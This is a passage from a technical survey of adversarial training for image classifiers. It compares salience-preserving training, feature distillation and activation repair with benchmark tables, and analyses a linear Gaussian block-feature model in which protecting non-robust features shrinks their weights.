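The most direct method is to stop training attacks from touching the parts of an image that matter. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, call their version SIP-AT. An annotator, either a person or another network, marks the pixels that are important for recognising the object. The resulting salience map $M(x)$ is 1 at the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm computes the usual training perturbation $\delta$ and multiplies it by the inverse of the map:

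$$\delta' = \delta \cdot (1 - M(x))$$

The rest of the procedure is standard adversarial training. Because the training attack cannot change the marked pixels, the network can learn any feature that stays correlated with the label when the other pixels are perturbed. Such features include every robust feature and some non-robust features in the marked regions. Redgrave and Czajka aim to let the network learn the extra non-robust features without losing overall robustness.

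For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), they made the maps automatically. They measured how sensitive an adversarially trained network's output was to each pixel value, then marked the smallest set of values that accounted for at least half of the total sensitivity. For CUB-200-2011, a dataset of 200 bird species, they also used hand-drawn outlines of the birds.

They trained with a budget of 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack at four budgets. During testing, the attacker could change every pixel, including those left unchanged during training. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

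| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SIP-AT | 82.3% | 77.7% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Standard adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.7% | 63.0% | 36.5% |
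| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | Standard adversarial | 57.4% | 50.7% | 44.2% | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | SIP-AT | 63.9% | 55.0% | 46.7% | 32.1% | 13.0% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | Standard adversarial | 37.4% | 30.8% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | SIP-AT, human maps | 58.3% | 49.2% | 40.0% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| Birds, DenseNet-121 | SIP-AT, automatic maps | 63.3% | 50.1% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% |

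SIP-AT always improves clean accuracy, but its advantage in robust accuracy usually shrinks as the perturbation budget grows, and often reverses. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy is 1.2 points higher at 1/255 and 9.0 points lower at 8/255. At 8/255, clean error falls by 2.2 points, but boundary error rises from 38.3% to 49.6%.

The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 are an exception, since SIP-AT leads at every budget, but the baseline is weak. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training at the same budget, it reached 85.0% on clean images and 44.3% under AutoAttack, better than both ResNet-18 rows in the table.

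Redgrave and Czajka also tested PART, which takes the opposite approach. It reduces the training budget outside the important regions, so the attack concentrates on the pixels that SIP-AT would leave alone. With the ResNet-18, PART scored 80.0% on clean images and 34.9% at 8/255, close to SIP-AT's 82.3% and 35.1%. Both methods beat the baseline by more than six points under attack despite choosing opposite regions, so the choice of region is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

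A simpler explanation is that both methods weaken the training attack. The bird results support this. Friendly adversarial training, which uses the mildest perturbation that still fools the network, needs no map. With the DenseNet it scored 60.7% on clean images and 7.8% at 8/255, and it beat SIP-AT with human maps at every budget in between. Redgrave and Czajka report no results for random maps covering the same number of pixels, which would have been a useful control.

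The type of map did matter on the birds. Automatic maps gave higher clean accuracy than human ones but much lower accuracy at large perturbation budgets. The automatic maps sometimes included objects that help predict the label but aren't part of the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder.

### Copying features from an undefended network

SIP-AT chooses which features to keep by their location. An older method, Vanilla Feature Distillation, is guided by a network that already uses the predictive features. In *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022) first train a "vanilla" network on clean images and freeze it. They then adversarially train a second network of the same design and penalise it when its internal activations differ from those of the vanilla network.

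Let $F_{\text{van}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{adv}}(x)$ be the activations of the two networks at a chosen layer, and let $x'$ be the attacked version of image $x$. The distillation loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{KD}} = \lVert F_{\text{adv}}(x') - F_{\text{van}}(x)\rVert_2 + \lVert F_{\text{adv}}(x) - F_{\text{van}}(x)\rVert_2$$

and the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \beta L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{KD}}$$

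The vanilla network receives only the clean image. The second network has to produce the same activations whether the image is clean or attacked.

This works only if the second network can get the same information from something more stable than the original pattern. In the toy problem, an attacked positive example can have a small input of $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$, which is also the usual value for a clean negative example. No function of the small input alone can give $+1$ for one and $-1$ for the other. The network would have to rely on the large input, which sometimes disagrees with the small one. The two parts of the distillation loss therefore conflict for a feature that an attack can completely reverse.

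Cao and colleagues added their method to several kinds of adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 before and after adding distillation. TRADES is the variant from Zhang and colleagues, MART gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies, and ALP trains the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images.

| Baseline | Clean | 20-step PGD | C&W |
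|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.1% → 87.5% | 53.5% → 54.7% | 53.2% → 55.5% |
| MART | 82.3% → 88.7% | 55.4% → 54.6% | 46.3% → 47.1% |
| ALP | 83.7% → 88.3% | 51.8% → 52.6% | 29.7% → 33.1% |

Most of the benefit is on clean images. With TRADES, clean error falls by 6.4 points, boundary error under PGD rises by 5.2 points and adversarial error falls by 1.2 points. The gains with TRADES are larger on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy rises from 56.0% to 67.3% and accuracy under PGD rises from 25.4% to 30.1%.

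Cao and colleagues report that distillation raised the "robust accuracy" of TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 4.3 points on average. That average includes attacks computed on a different network and then transferred. The transferred attacks barely affected the defended networks, so accuracy against them mostly followed clean accuracy and rose by 6.3 points. Against attacks computed on the defended network itself, accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points.

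The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, and gains of this size can disappear under it, as happened with CAS and CIFS. The ALP results are also a reason for caution, because the same network was 51.8% accurate against PGD but only 29.7% against C&W. Still, a defence that cut clean error by six points without raising adversarial error would be worth having, so the method deserves a stronger test.

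Cao and colleagues also report that increasing $\lambda$, the weight on distillation, raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. They attribute this to the network's growing reliance on non-robust features.

Later methods still use a clean network for guidance but are more selective about what they copy from it. *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement* (2025) combines distillation with a form of suppression. It matches features of attacked images to a pre-trained network's clean features and removes the features that the attack has confused.

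In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) aim to retain non-robust features during training. They insert a small module into a pre-trained network and train the module to separate robust from non-robust components, but they keep only the robust branch at test time. In one CIFAR-10 test, their network was 94.3% accurate on clean images and 93.8% accurate under AutoAttack.

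These figures are not comparable with the others here because the attacker targets the original network without knowing about the added module. Accuracy under PGD was 97.6%, higher than on clean images, which suggests that the module had learned to recognise traces of attacks on that network. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if an attacker compromises the module, robustness falls to that of the original network.

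### Repairing activations instead of deleting them

Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR) aims to recover information after an attack has disrupted it. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), argued that methods such as CAS and CIFS throw away useful cues when they damp non-robust channels. Their module works on individual activations near the end of the network:

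1. A small network scores each activation for robustness and turns the scores into a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1.
2. The mask splits the activations $f$ into a robust part, $f^+ = m \cdot f$, and a non-robust part, $f^- = (1-m)\cdot f$.
3. A second small network, $R$, computes a correction to the non-robust part:

$$\tilde{f}^- = f^- + (1-m)\cdot R(f^-)$$

4. The module adds $f^+$ and $\tilde{f}^-$ together and passes the result to the next layer.

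Two extra losses train the module through an auxiliary classifier. Let $p^+$, $p^-$ and $\tilde{p}^-$ be the probabilities that this classifier assigns when it receives the robust part, the non-robust part and the repaired part. For an image with label $y$, the losses are

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\log p^+_y - \log p^-_{y'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{rec}} = -\log \tilde{p}^-_y$$

where $y'$ is the wrong class to which the full network gives the highest score. The separation loss is small when the robust part indicates the correct class and the non-robust part indicates the most tempting wrong one. The recalibration loss is small when the repaired part indicates the correct class. Kim and colleagues add both, with equal weight, to the ordinary adversarial training loss.

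On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at 8/255, FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.1% to 46.4%, compared with 44.2% for CAS and 43.9% for CIFS. The gain that Kim and colleagues highlight is 8.6 points, for a different network on SVHN under PGD. This gain fell to 4.8 points when they counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four of their standard attacks.

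A version of FSR trained to delete non-robust activations instead of repairing them scored 45.0% under AutoAttack, 1.5 points below the full method. But a version that applied the correction to all activations, without separating them first, scored 45.5%. More than half of FSR's gain over plain adversarial training therefore did not depend on identifying non-robust activations.

Repair also improved accuracy when Kim and colleagues passed only the non-robust part to the next layer, raising it from 28.4% to 44.5% under AutoAttack. They take this as evidence that the correction recovers useful cues. But $R$ is a three-layer network trained to make its output predict the label, so it is hard to tell whether it recovers existing cues or replaces them with new ones. Gonçalves and colleagues similarly argue that modules of this kind mainly add parameters and that their contribution to robustness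 is difficult to interpret.

The bigger problem for preservation is that clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 81.5% in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so FSR reduced boundary error by 5.9 points but increased clean error by 3.6. One would expect the opposite from a method that keeps predictive information. Kim and colleagues explain that clean images contain no maliciously altered activations, so searching for such activations and changing them can destroy useful information. They also note that the loss depends on the dataset. With the same network on SVHN, clean accuracy rose very slightly.

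FTA2C, a 2026 successor by Gao, Liu and colleagues, refines the repair by aligning the features of clean and attacked images more closely. Gonçalves and colleagues tested both methods on the same 18 combinations of dataset, network and training method as CAS and CIFS. FSR improved accuracy under AutoAttack in 14 combinations and FTA2C in 11. The average gains were only about 0.2 points for FSR and 0.1 for FTA2C, and individual results ranged from 1.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. FSR lowered clean accuracy in 16 combinations and FTA2C in 17.

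FTA2C also adds 10.7 million parameters to a ResNet-18 that has 11.2 million, while FSR adds 1.3 million. A3, which attenuates channels and adds only 0.3 million, beat both under AutoAttack in every combination. On this evidence, milder suppression now works better than repair, although A3 is Gonçalves and colleagues' own method and most of its gain comes from its training losses.

### What training does to a feature it leaves alone

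Of these methods, SIP-AT is the clearest case of preservation. It loses at large budgets because nothing in training makes a network less sensitive to changes that are absent from the training data. In the defence matrix, SIP-AT sets the entries for the marked pixels to zero.

One training step in the toy problem shows the effect. The example has label $+1$, both features are correct, so $f_L = f_S = 1$, and each weight starts at 0.5. The loss is the negative margin and the step size is 0.1, so each weight grows by 0.1 times its feature's value after the training perturbation. A preserving step perturbs only the large input, while a protecting step perturbs only the small one.

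| | Before the step | After a preserving step | After a protecting step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input perturbed in training | – | Large, by 0.2 | Small, by 0.2 |
| Perturbed feature values ($f_L$, $f_S$) | – | 0.8, 1 | 1, −1 |
| New weights ($w_L$, $w_S$) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.60, 0.40 |
| Margin on the clean example | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Margin if an attacker moves both inputs by 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.14 | 0.08 |

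The preserving step increases the weight on the small feature and improves the clean margin, but the attack does slightly more damage. After the protecting step, the classifier classifies the attacked example correctly. The clean margin does not change, because the weight gained by the large feature equals the weight lost by the small one.

The same reasoning roughly indicates how much protection SIP-AT gives up. If a map marks the pixels that carry at least half of a linear classifier's total absolute weight, training prepares the classifier for at most half the damage an unrestricted $\ell_\infty$ attacker can do. SIP-AT's automatic maps follow this rule, although they come from a separate network and the networks are not linear.

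Larger attack budgets also make it harder to achieve both clean accuracy and robustness. Many methods, including Cao and colleagues', minimise the sum of a clean loss and an adversarial loss. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) shows theoretically and experimentally that the gradients of these two losses conflict more as the budget grows. It proposes instead combining them with a factor that depends on the conflict.

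The toy problem has the same property. The clean objective pushes the weights in the direction $(0.8,\ 0.9)$, and the adversarial objective in the direction $(0.8-\epsilon,\ 0.9-10\epsilon)$. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if they are opposite. It is almost exactly 1 at a budget of 0.01, 0.55 at 0.1 and −0.34 at 0.2. With a small budget, both objectives increase the weight on the small feature, so there is little reason to give it up. Once the budget passes 0.09, the adversarial objective reduces that weight, and any method that preserves the feature does worse under attack.

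Redgrave and Czajka reply that large perturbation budgets matter less than the usual benchmarks imply. They showed 330 people clean and attacked photographs of birds and asked which ones were altered. The participants usually missed the smallest perturbations, identified most of those at 4/255 and above, and were right more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small perturbations are the greater danger, especially in systems where a human operator could spot an attack.

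This is a reasonable argument for such systems, but many classifiers process images that nobody looks at, and a visible attack on those classifiers works as well as an invisible one. The participants also knew that some images were altered and had seen examples, so an operator who was not expecting an attack would probably notice fewer of the altered images.

Even at small budgets, the benefit of preservation varies. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, SIP-AT beat standard adversarial training by 4.4 points at 1/255 and 2.6 points at 2/255. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.2 points ahead at 1/255 and no longer ahead at 2/255.

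## The case for protecting non-robust features during training

SIP-AT excludes the features it preserves from the training perturbation, whereas protection directs the perturbation at the features an attacker can most easily reverse.

Tanner and colleagues argue for protection using a mathematical model of linear classifiers. The model is much simpler than a deep network, but it lets them control properties that nobody can in photographs, such as how much each feature varies and how far an attacker can move it. They can also calculate the trained classifier's errors exactly instead of estimating them from experiments.

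### Gaussian inputs and a teacher

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$. A fixed list of weights $\theta_0$, known as the teacher, sets the label:

$$y = \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\theta_0^{\top}x}{\sqrt d} + \tau\,\xi\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\tau$ controls how often the noise flips the teacher's label. The classifier, or student, has weights $\theta$ and predicts the sign of $\theta^{\top}x/\sqrt d$. It learns from $n$ labelled examples without access to $\theta_0$. The theory applies when $n$ and $d$ are both very large and their ratio $\alpha = n/d$, the sample complexity ratio, stays fixed.

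The block feature model sorts the features into blocks and treats all the features in a block alike. Four diagonal matrices describe the blocks:

| Matrix | Entry for block $\ell$ | What the entry sets |
|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma_x$ | $\psi_\ell$ | The variance of each feature |
| $\Sigma_\theta$ | $t_\ell$ | The average squared teacher weight, or relevance to the label |
| $\Sigma_\upsilon$ | $\Upsilon_\ell$ | Exposure: how far the attacker can move the feature at test time |
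| $\Sigma_\delta$ | $\Delta_\ell$ | Protection: how far the training perturbation can move the feature |

At one point the paper's text swaps the descriptions of $\Upsilon$ and $\Delta$. The meanings in the table follow its equations.

At test time, the attacker may choose any perturbation $v$ with $v^{\top}\Sigma_\upsilon^{-1}v \le \varepsilon_g^2$, where $\varepsilon_g$ is the attack budget. Training uses the same rule with the defence matrix $\Sigma_\delta$ and a separate budget $\varepsilon_t$. If $\Sigma_\delta$ is the identity matrix, the allowed perturbations fill a ball of radius $\varepsilon_t$. Other choices stretch the ball so that it extends $\varepsilon_t\sqrt{\Delta_\ell}$ along a feature in block $\ell$.

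These attacks are tiny compared with the inputs. With 1,000 features of average variance 1, a typical input has a length of about 32, while attacks in the main experiments are limited to a length of 0.2. If all the features have the same variance, an attack of that length along the classifier's weight vector moves the score by 0.2 standard deviations.

Tanner and colleagues measure the usefulness and robustness of a block much as Ilyas and colleagues do, with the block's contribution to the teacher's score as the feature. If block $\ell$ contains a share $\phi_\ell$ of the features, their definitions give

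$$U_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\phi_\ell\,\psi_\ell\,t_\ell}{\sqrt{\rho+\tau^2}}, \qquad R_\ell = U_\ell - \varepsilon_g\sqrt{\phi_\ell\,\Upsilon_\ell\,t_\ell}$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the teacher's score. A higher variance $\psi_\ell$ makes a block more useful but does not help the attacker. If two blocks have the same relevance and exposure, the one with the lower variance is therefore less robust.

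Their main comparison of defences uses two blocks of features, with variances of 5 and 0.2. Teacher weights have the same typical size in both blocks, and the attacker can move features equally far in either. If the blocks contain equal numbers of features and each matrix is scaled to have an average diagonal entry of 1, the variances become 1.92 and 0.077. With $\tau = 0.05$, the high-variance block has usefulness 0.77 and robustness 0.62. The low-variance block has usefulness 0.03 and robustness −0.11, so it is useful but non-robust.

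The paper's figure caption describes the two blocks as equally useful, but its listed settings make the robust block 25 times as useful. This affects how far the example generalises, because a classifier loses little information by relying less on such a weak non-robust block.

### From the worst perturbation to a margin penalty

The margin penalty introduced earlier comes from solving the inner maximisation exactly. Let $g$ be a loss that falls as the margin rises, such as the logistic loss $g(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$. The worst perturbation is then the one that lowers the margin most, and it follows in three steps:

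1. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,\theta^{\top}\delta/\sqrt d$. Nothing else in the loss depends on $\delta$.
2. Write $\delta = \Sigma_\delta^{1/2}u$. The constraint on $\delta$ then becomes $\lVert u\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon_t$, which is an ordinary ball.
3. The change in the margin is now $y\,(\Sigma_\delta^{1/2}\theta)^{\top}u/\sqrt d$. It is most negative when $u$ has length $\varepsilon_t$ and points directly against $y\,\Sigma_\delta^{1/2}\theta$. The margin then falls by $\varepsilon_t$ times the length of $\Sigma_\delta^{1/2}\theta$, divided by $\sqrt d$.

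The length of $\Sigma_\delta^{1/2}\theta$ is $\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\theta}$, so adversarial training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\!\left(\frac{y_i\,\theta^{\top}x_i}{\sqrt d} - \varepsilon_t\,\frac{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta}}{\sqrt d}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights equally in every direction. The margin penalty is the same for every training example, although its effect on the loss depends on the example's margin.

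The worst perturbation itself is

$$\delta^{*} = -\,y\,\varepsilon_t\,\frac{\Sigma_\delta\,\theta}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta}}$$

The perturbation moves feature $i$ by an amount proportional to $\Delta_i\theta_i$, the feature's protection times its current weight. Training therefore concentrates on features that the classifier relies on and the defence matrix leaves exposed. As a weight approaches zero, so does the perturbation to that feature, and the pressure to reduce the weight further disappears.

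In the earlier toy problem, the pressure on the small feature did not depend on its weight, so enough protection drove the weight to zero. In Tanner and colleagues' model, protection reduces a weight but never to zero, unless all the classifier's weights are zero.

Many practical defences save time by taking a single gradient step instead of solving the inner maximisation. Tanner and colleagues also analysed a one-step version, in which the penalty becomes $\varepsilon_t\,\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\theta/(\sqrt d\,\lVert\theta\rVert_2)$. This penalty is identical to the full version's when the defence is uniform, and the errors behaved similarly in their other comparisons.

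### Exact errors from a few summary statistics

The trained weights depend on the random training examples, and with thousands of features there is no simple formula for each weight. The classifier's error rates are easier to predict because random differences between training sets average out in high dimensions. Two classifiers trained on different samples of the same size therefore have almost the same error rates. The paper's main theorem, Theorem 3.1, gives these rates exactly in the high-dimensional limit.

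The errors depend on how the trained weights $\hat\theta$ relate to the teacher, the data and the attack:

- $m = \theta_0^{\top}\Sigma_x\hat\theta/d$ measures how well the classifier's score agrees with the teacher's.
- $q = \hat\theta^{\top}\Sigma_x\hat\theta/d$ is the variance of the classifier's score.
- $A = \hat\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\upsilon\hat\theta/d$ measures how much weight the classifier puts where the attacker is strong.

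The first two, together with the label noise, give a correlation $r = m/\sqrt{(\rho+\tau^2)\,q}$ between the classifier's score and the noisy score that sets the label. Two Gaussian scores with correlation $r$ have different signs with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$, so

$$E_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

For boundary error, the quantity that matters is the attack's reach. An attack can move the score by up to $\varepsilon_g\sqrt{A}$, or $\kappa = \varepsilon_g\sqrt{A/q}$ standard deviations. Boundary error is the probability that the classifier is right but its score is less than $\kappa$ standard deviations from zero. In terms of the standard Gaussian density $\varphi$ and its cumulative distribution $\Phi$, the paper's formula becomes

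$$E_{\text{bnd}} = 2\int_0^{\kappa}\varphi(s)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,s}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)ds$$

Without label noise, a classifier that copies the teacher's weights exactly has zero clean error. In the two-block setting, its reach $\kappa$ is 0.2 and its boundary error is 15.9%, because that share of inputs has a score within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. Copying the teacher therefore does not make a classifier robust, and any improvement requires weights that differ from the teacher's.

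In their main results, Tanner and colleagues count every flipped prediction as an error. One could object that an attack on a perfect copy also changes the teacher's answer, so the original label may no longer be right. They also define a class-preserving error that excludes such attacks, and it lies between clean and adversarial error.

One can find $m$, $q$ and $A$ without training a classifier by solving eight equations in eight unknowns. Four of the unknowns, $m$, $q$, $P$ and $V$, describe the trained classifier. $P = \hat\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\hat\theta/d$ sets the size of the margin penalty, and $V$ measures how sensitive the fit is to individual examples. The other four, $\hat m$, $\hat q$, $\hat V$ and $\hat P$, describe how training acts on the weights. Four of the equations involve the loss, the training budget and $\alpha$, and the other four involve the variances, the teacher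 and the defence matrix. Each group depends on values from the other, so one alternates between them until the values stop changing. $A$ then follows directly from the solution.

The proof constructs an algorithm that minimises the training loss, and these equations track its average progress at every step. In simulations with 1,000 features, averaged over 20 runs, the errors of trained classifiers agreed well with the theory. However, the theory is exact only for a model with Gaussian inputs, a linear teacher and a defence matrix chosen independently of the teacher's particular weights.

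### How protection changes each weight

The same equations show what protection does to an individual feature. When data are abundant, three forces on each weight have to balance. The labels pull the weight on feature $i$ towards its teacher weight $\theta_{0,i}$. As the weight grows, the loss flattens out and resists further growth. The margin penalty adds to that resistance in proportion to the feature's protection. With $\omega_i$ for the variance of feature $i$ and $\delta_i$ for its protection (its entry in $\Sigma_\delta$), the balance is

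$$\hat m\,\omega_i\,\theta_{0,i} = \hat V\,\omega_i\,\theta_i + \hat P\,\delta_i\,\theta_i$$

The ridge penalty would add a term $\lambda\theta_i$ to the right-hand side. The other forces grow in proportion to the amount of data, so the effect of a fixed ridge penalty becomes negligible. Random error from the finite sample also fades. Solving for the weight gives

$$\theta_i \;\propto\; \frac{\theta_{0,i}}{1 + c\,\delta_i/\omega_i}, \qquad c = \frac{\hat P}{\hat V}$$

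The constant $c$ is zero without adversarial training and grows with the training budget. It also depends on the loss, the data and the defence matrix, and its value comes from solving the full set of equations.

Without adversarial training, the formula returns the teacher's weights up to an overall scale, which doesn't affect the predictions. Adversarial training shrinks each weight by a factor that depends on the feature's protection divided by its variance. Protecting a feature therefore reduces the classifier's reliance on it by a graded amount, halving its weight when $c\,\delta_i$ equals the feature's variance.

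As in the Gaussian example from Ilyas and colleagues, low-variance features lose the largest share of their weight even when every feature gets the same protection. Tanner and colleagues also study data in which the variance falls steadily from one feature to the next, as it does in natural images. In one of their settings, the $i$-th feature's variance is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. Suppose a uniform defence is weak enough that the first feature loses only 0.1% of its weight. The hundredth feature, whose variance is 1,000 times smaller, then loses half its weight, and the thousandth feature loses 97%.

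Uniform protection therefore affects non-robust features most, without requiring anyone to identify them. This gives it a practical advantage over CAS and feature repair, which must identify non-robust activations, and over SIP-AT, which needs a map of the important pixels. Tanner and colleagues attribute this effect to margins, arguing that robust features vary more, so a perturbation of the same size disturbs them less.

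### Comparing defences in the two-block model

The two-block setting shows how much the choice of defence matrix adds to this built-in preference. Tanner and colleagues compare three defences, which protect the robust and non-robust blocks in the ratios 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2. The weights in the table are calculated from the formula above and do not appear in the paper. They assume equal blocks, with each matrix scaled to an average of 1 and $c$ fixed at 0.1 for illustration. The last column is the weight on a non-robust feature relative to a robust one with the same teacher weight.

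| Defence | Protection (robust, non-robust) | Robust weight kept | Non-robust weight kept | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Perturb only the robust block | 2, 0 | 91% | 100% | 1.10 |
| Protect the robust block more | 1.33, 0.67 | 94% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 95% | 43% | 0.46 |
| Protect the non-robust block more | 0.67, 1.33 | 97% | 37% | 0.38 |
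| Perturb only the non-robust block | 0, 2 | 100% | 28% | 0.28 |

Under the uniform defence, the robust block keeps $1/(1 + 0.1/1.92) = 95\%$ of its weight and the non-robust block keeps $1/(1 + 0.1/0.077) = 43\%$. The ratio of the non-robust fraction to the robust fraction is 0.46.

The 2:1 defence favours the robust block but still removes far more weight from the non-robust one. The robust block's variance is 25 times larger, so it would need 25 times as much protection for both blocks to lose the same proportion of their weight. Calling the 2:1 defence "protecting robust features" is therefore misleading, because it is mainly a weaker defence of the non-robust features.

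The second row is the linear counterpart of preservation. It shifts weight towards the non-robust features, as in the toy problem. It is a limiting case because the theory requires some protection for every block.

The training budget matters as much as the defence matrix. If $c$ is 0.01, the relative weights under the 2:1, uniform and 1:2 defences are 0.93, 0.89 and 0.86. If $c$ is 1, they are 0.18, 0.11 and 0.07. However large $c$ becomes, they never fall below 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. In a real comparison, $c$ would differ somewhat between defences with the same budget, so the gaps in the table are approximate.

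With only two blocks, a uniform defence with a larger budget can match one that favours the non-robust block. A uniform defence with $c$ at about 0.14 gives the same relative weight, 0.38, as the 1:2 defence with $c$ at 0.1. When data are abundant, classifiers with the same relative weights make the same predictions, so training against a stronger uniform attack gives the same gain as aiming the defence at the non-robust block. With three or more blocks of different variances, this usually fails, because changing $c$ alone cannot set several ratios at once. The two-block comparison is therefore better evidence for protecting non-robust features at all than for dividing the protection in any particular way.

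The advantage of protection over suppression is that it keeps some of the information in the non-robust features. All the features in a block shrink by the same factor, so the classifier preserves their relative importance. But an attacker can exploit whatever weight remains. The formula gives the weights that training produces, which are not guaranteed to be the best ones under a given attack.

### Adversarial training as regularisation

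Regularisation means adding a penalty to the training loss to discourage certain solutions, usually ones with large weights. The margin penalty looks similar, and for small training budgets Tanner and colleagues show that adversarial training is approximately the same as minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g\!\left(\frac{y_i\,\theta^{\top}x_i}{\sqrt d}\right) + \tilde\lambda_1\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta} + \tilde\lambda_2\,\theta^{\top}\Sigma_\delta\,\theta$$

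This is ordinary training plus two penalties on the weights, both of which depend on the defence matrix. The first grows in proportion to the size of the weights. The second is a ridge penalty, which grows with the square of their size, and its strength differs for each feature.

The coefficients $\tilde\lambda_1$ and $\tilde\lambda_2$ depend on how many training examples have a negative margin after the penalty, and $\tilde\lambda_1$ also depends on those examples' margins. A training set with many examples near or beyond the decision boundary therefore produces stronger regularisation. In simulations, this approximation reproduced the general shape of the error curves but was less numerically stable.

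Even if adversarial training is a form of regularisation, tuning an ordinary ridge penalty may not replace it. Tanner and colleagues tested this with every matrix set to the identity, so that neither the data nor the defence favoured any direction. For each training budget, they chose the ridge strength that gave the lowest clean error. The clean error still depended on the training budget, so tuning the ridge penalty had not cancelled the effect of adversarial training.

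A ridge penalty shrinks the weights, which scales every margin down by the same proportion, whereas adversarial training subtracts the same amount from every margin. With the logistic loss, an example with margin $u$ influences the weights in proportion to $1/(1+e^{u})$, so an example with a margin of 0 has 28 times the influence of one with a margin of 4. Halving both margins reduces this ratio to 4.2, while subtracting 2 from both reduces it to 7.4. The two methods therefore give the examples different relative influence, and with limited data they learn different weights.

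The distinction is narrower when data are abundant. The ridge term and a uniform defence enter the balance of forces in the same place, so a ridge penalty of the right strength can produce the same relative weights. But that strength would have to grow with the number of examples, and tuning the penalty for clean error would not produce it, because with unlimited data the teacher's weights have the lowest clean error and need no penalty. A ridge penalty also penalises all directions equally, so in general it cannot copy a defence that protects some features more than others.

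Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, reached a similar result for regression, where a linear model predicts a number instead of a class. The model trains on a stream of new examples, each perturbed within an $\ell_2$ budget $b$. If training settles down, the final weights are those of a ridge regression, and the weight on a direction with variance $\omega$ is the true weight multiplied by

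$$\frac{\omega}{\omega + \lambda_{\text{eff}}}$$

This shrinkage matches the formula from Tanner and colleagues' model with a uniform defence, with $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ replacing $c$. Directions with variance far above $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ keep almost all their weight, and those far below it lose most of theirs. The agreement is reassuring because Sabelli used a different loss and followed training step by step.

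Sabelli also gives a formula for the strength of the penalty:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{b^2 + b\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\,s}{1 + b\sqrt{2/\pi}\;s}$$

where $s$ is the length of the weight vector divided by the typical size of the model's prediction errors on clean data. With a budget of 0.1, $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.80 when $s$ is 0.1, 0.083 when $s$ is 1 and 0.010 when $s$ is 10. The penalty is heavy while the weights are small and the errors large, and it eases as the fit improves. Somebody using ordinary ridge regression could reach the same final weights, but only by finding the value that adversarial training arrives at on its own.

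There is some evidence that this connection extends beyond linear models. Xing (2025), in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*, found that adversarially trained two-layer networks predict about as well as a linear model with a particular $\ell_2$ penalty.

One can also combine adversarial training with a penalty designed for the attack. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, extended the equations to ridge penalties that weight each feature differently. In these equations, the penalty and the protection add together, and both reduce a feature's weight. Of the penalties they compared, the dual norm of the perturbation, which is largest where the perturbation can move features farthest, produced the most robust classifier. Its advantage grew with the attack budget.

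They found a similar pattern for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, whose dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. With little data and a large attack budget, penalising that sum gave lower adversarial error than a ridge penalty, even after they tuned the strength of both. With as many examples as features, the best penalty changed gradually from the ridge penalty to the sum of absolute weights as the attack budget increased.

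## Which choice gives the smaller adversarial error as data grow

In the linear models where researchers can work this out, plentiful data may or may not remove the need for adversarial training's penalty on the weights, depending on how many types of feature the data contain. If the need disappears, the choice between protecting and suppressing non-robust features matters only for small datasets.

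### Robust learning needs more examples

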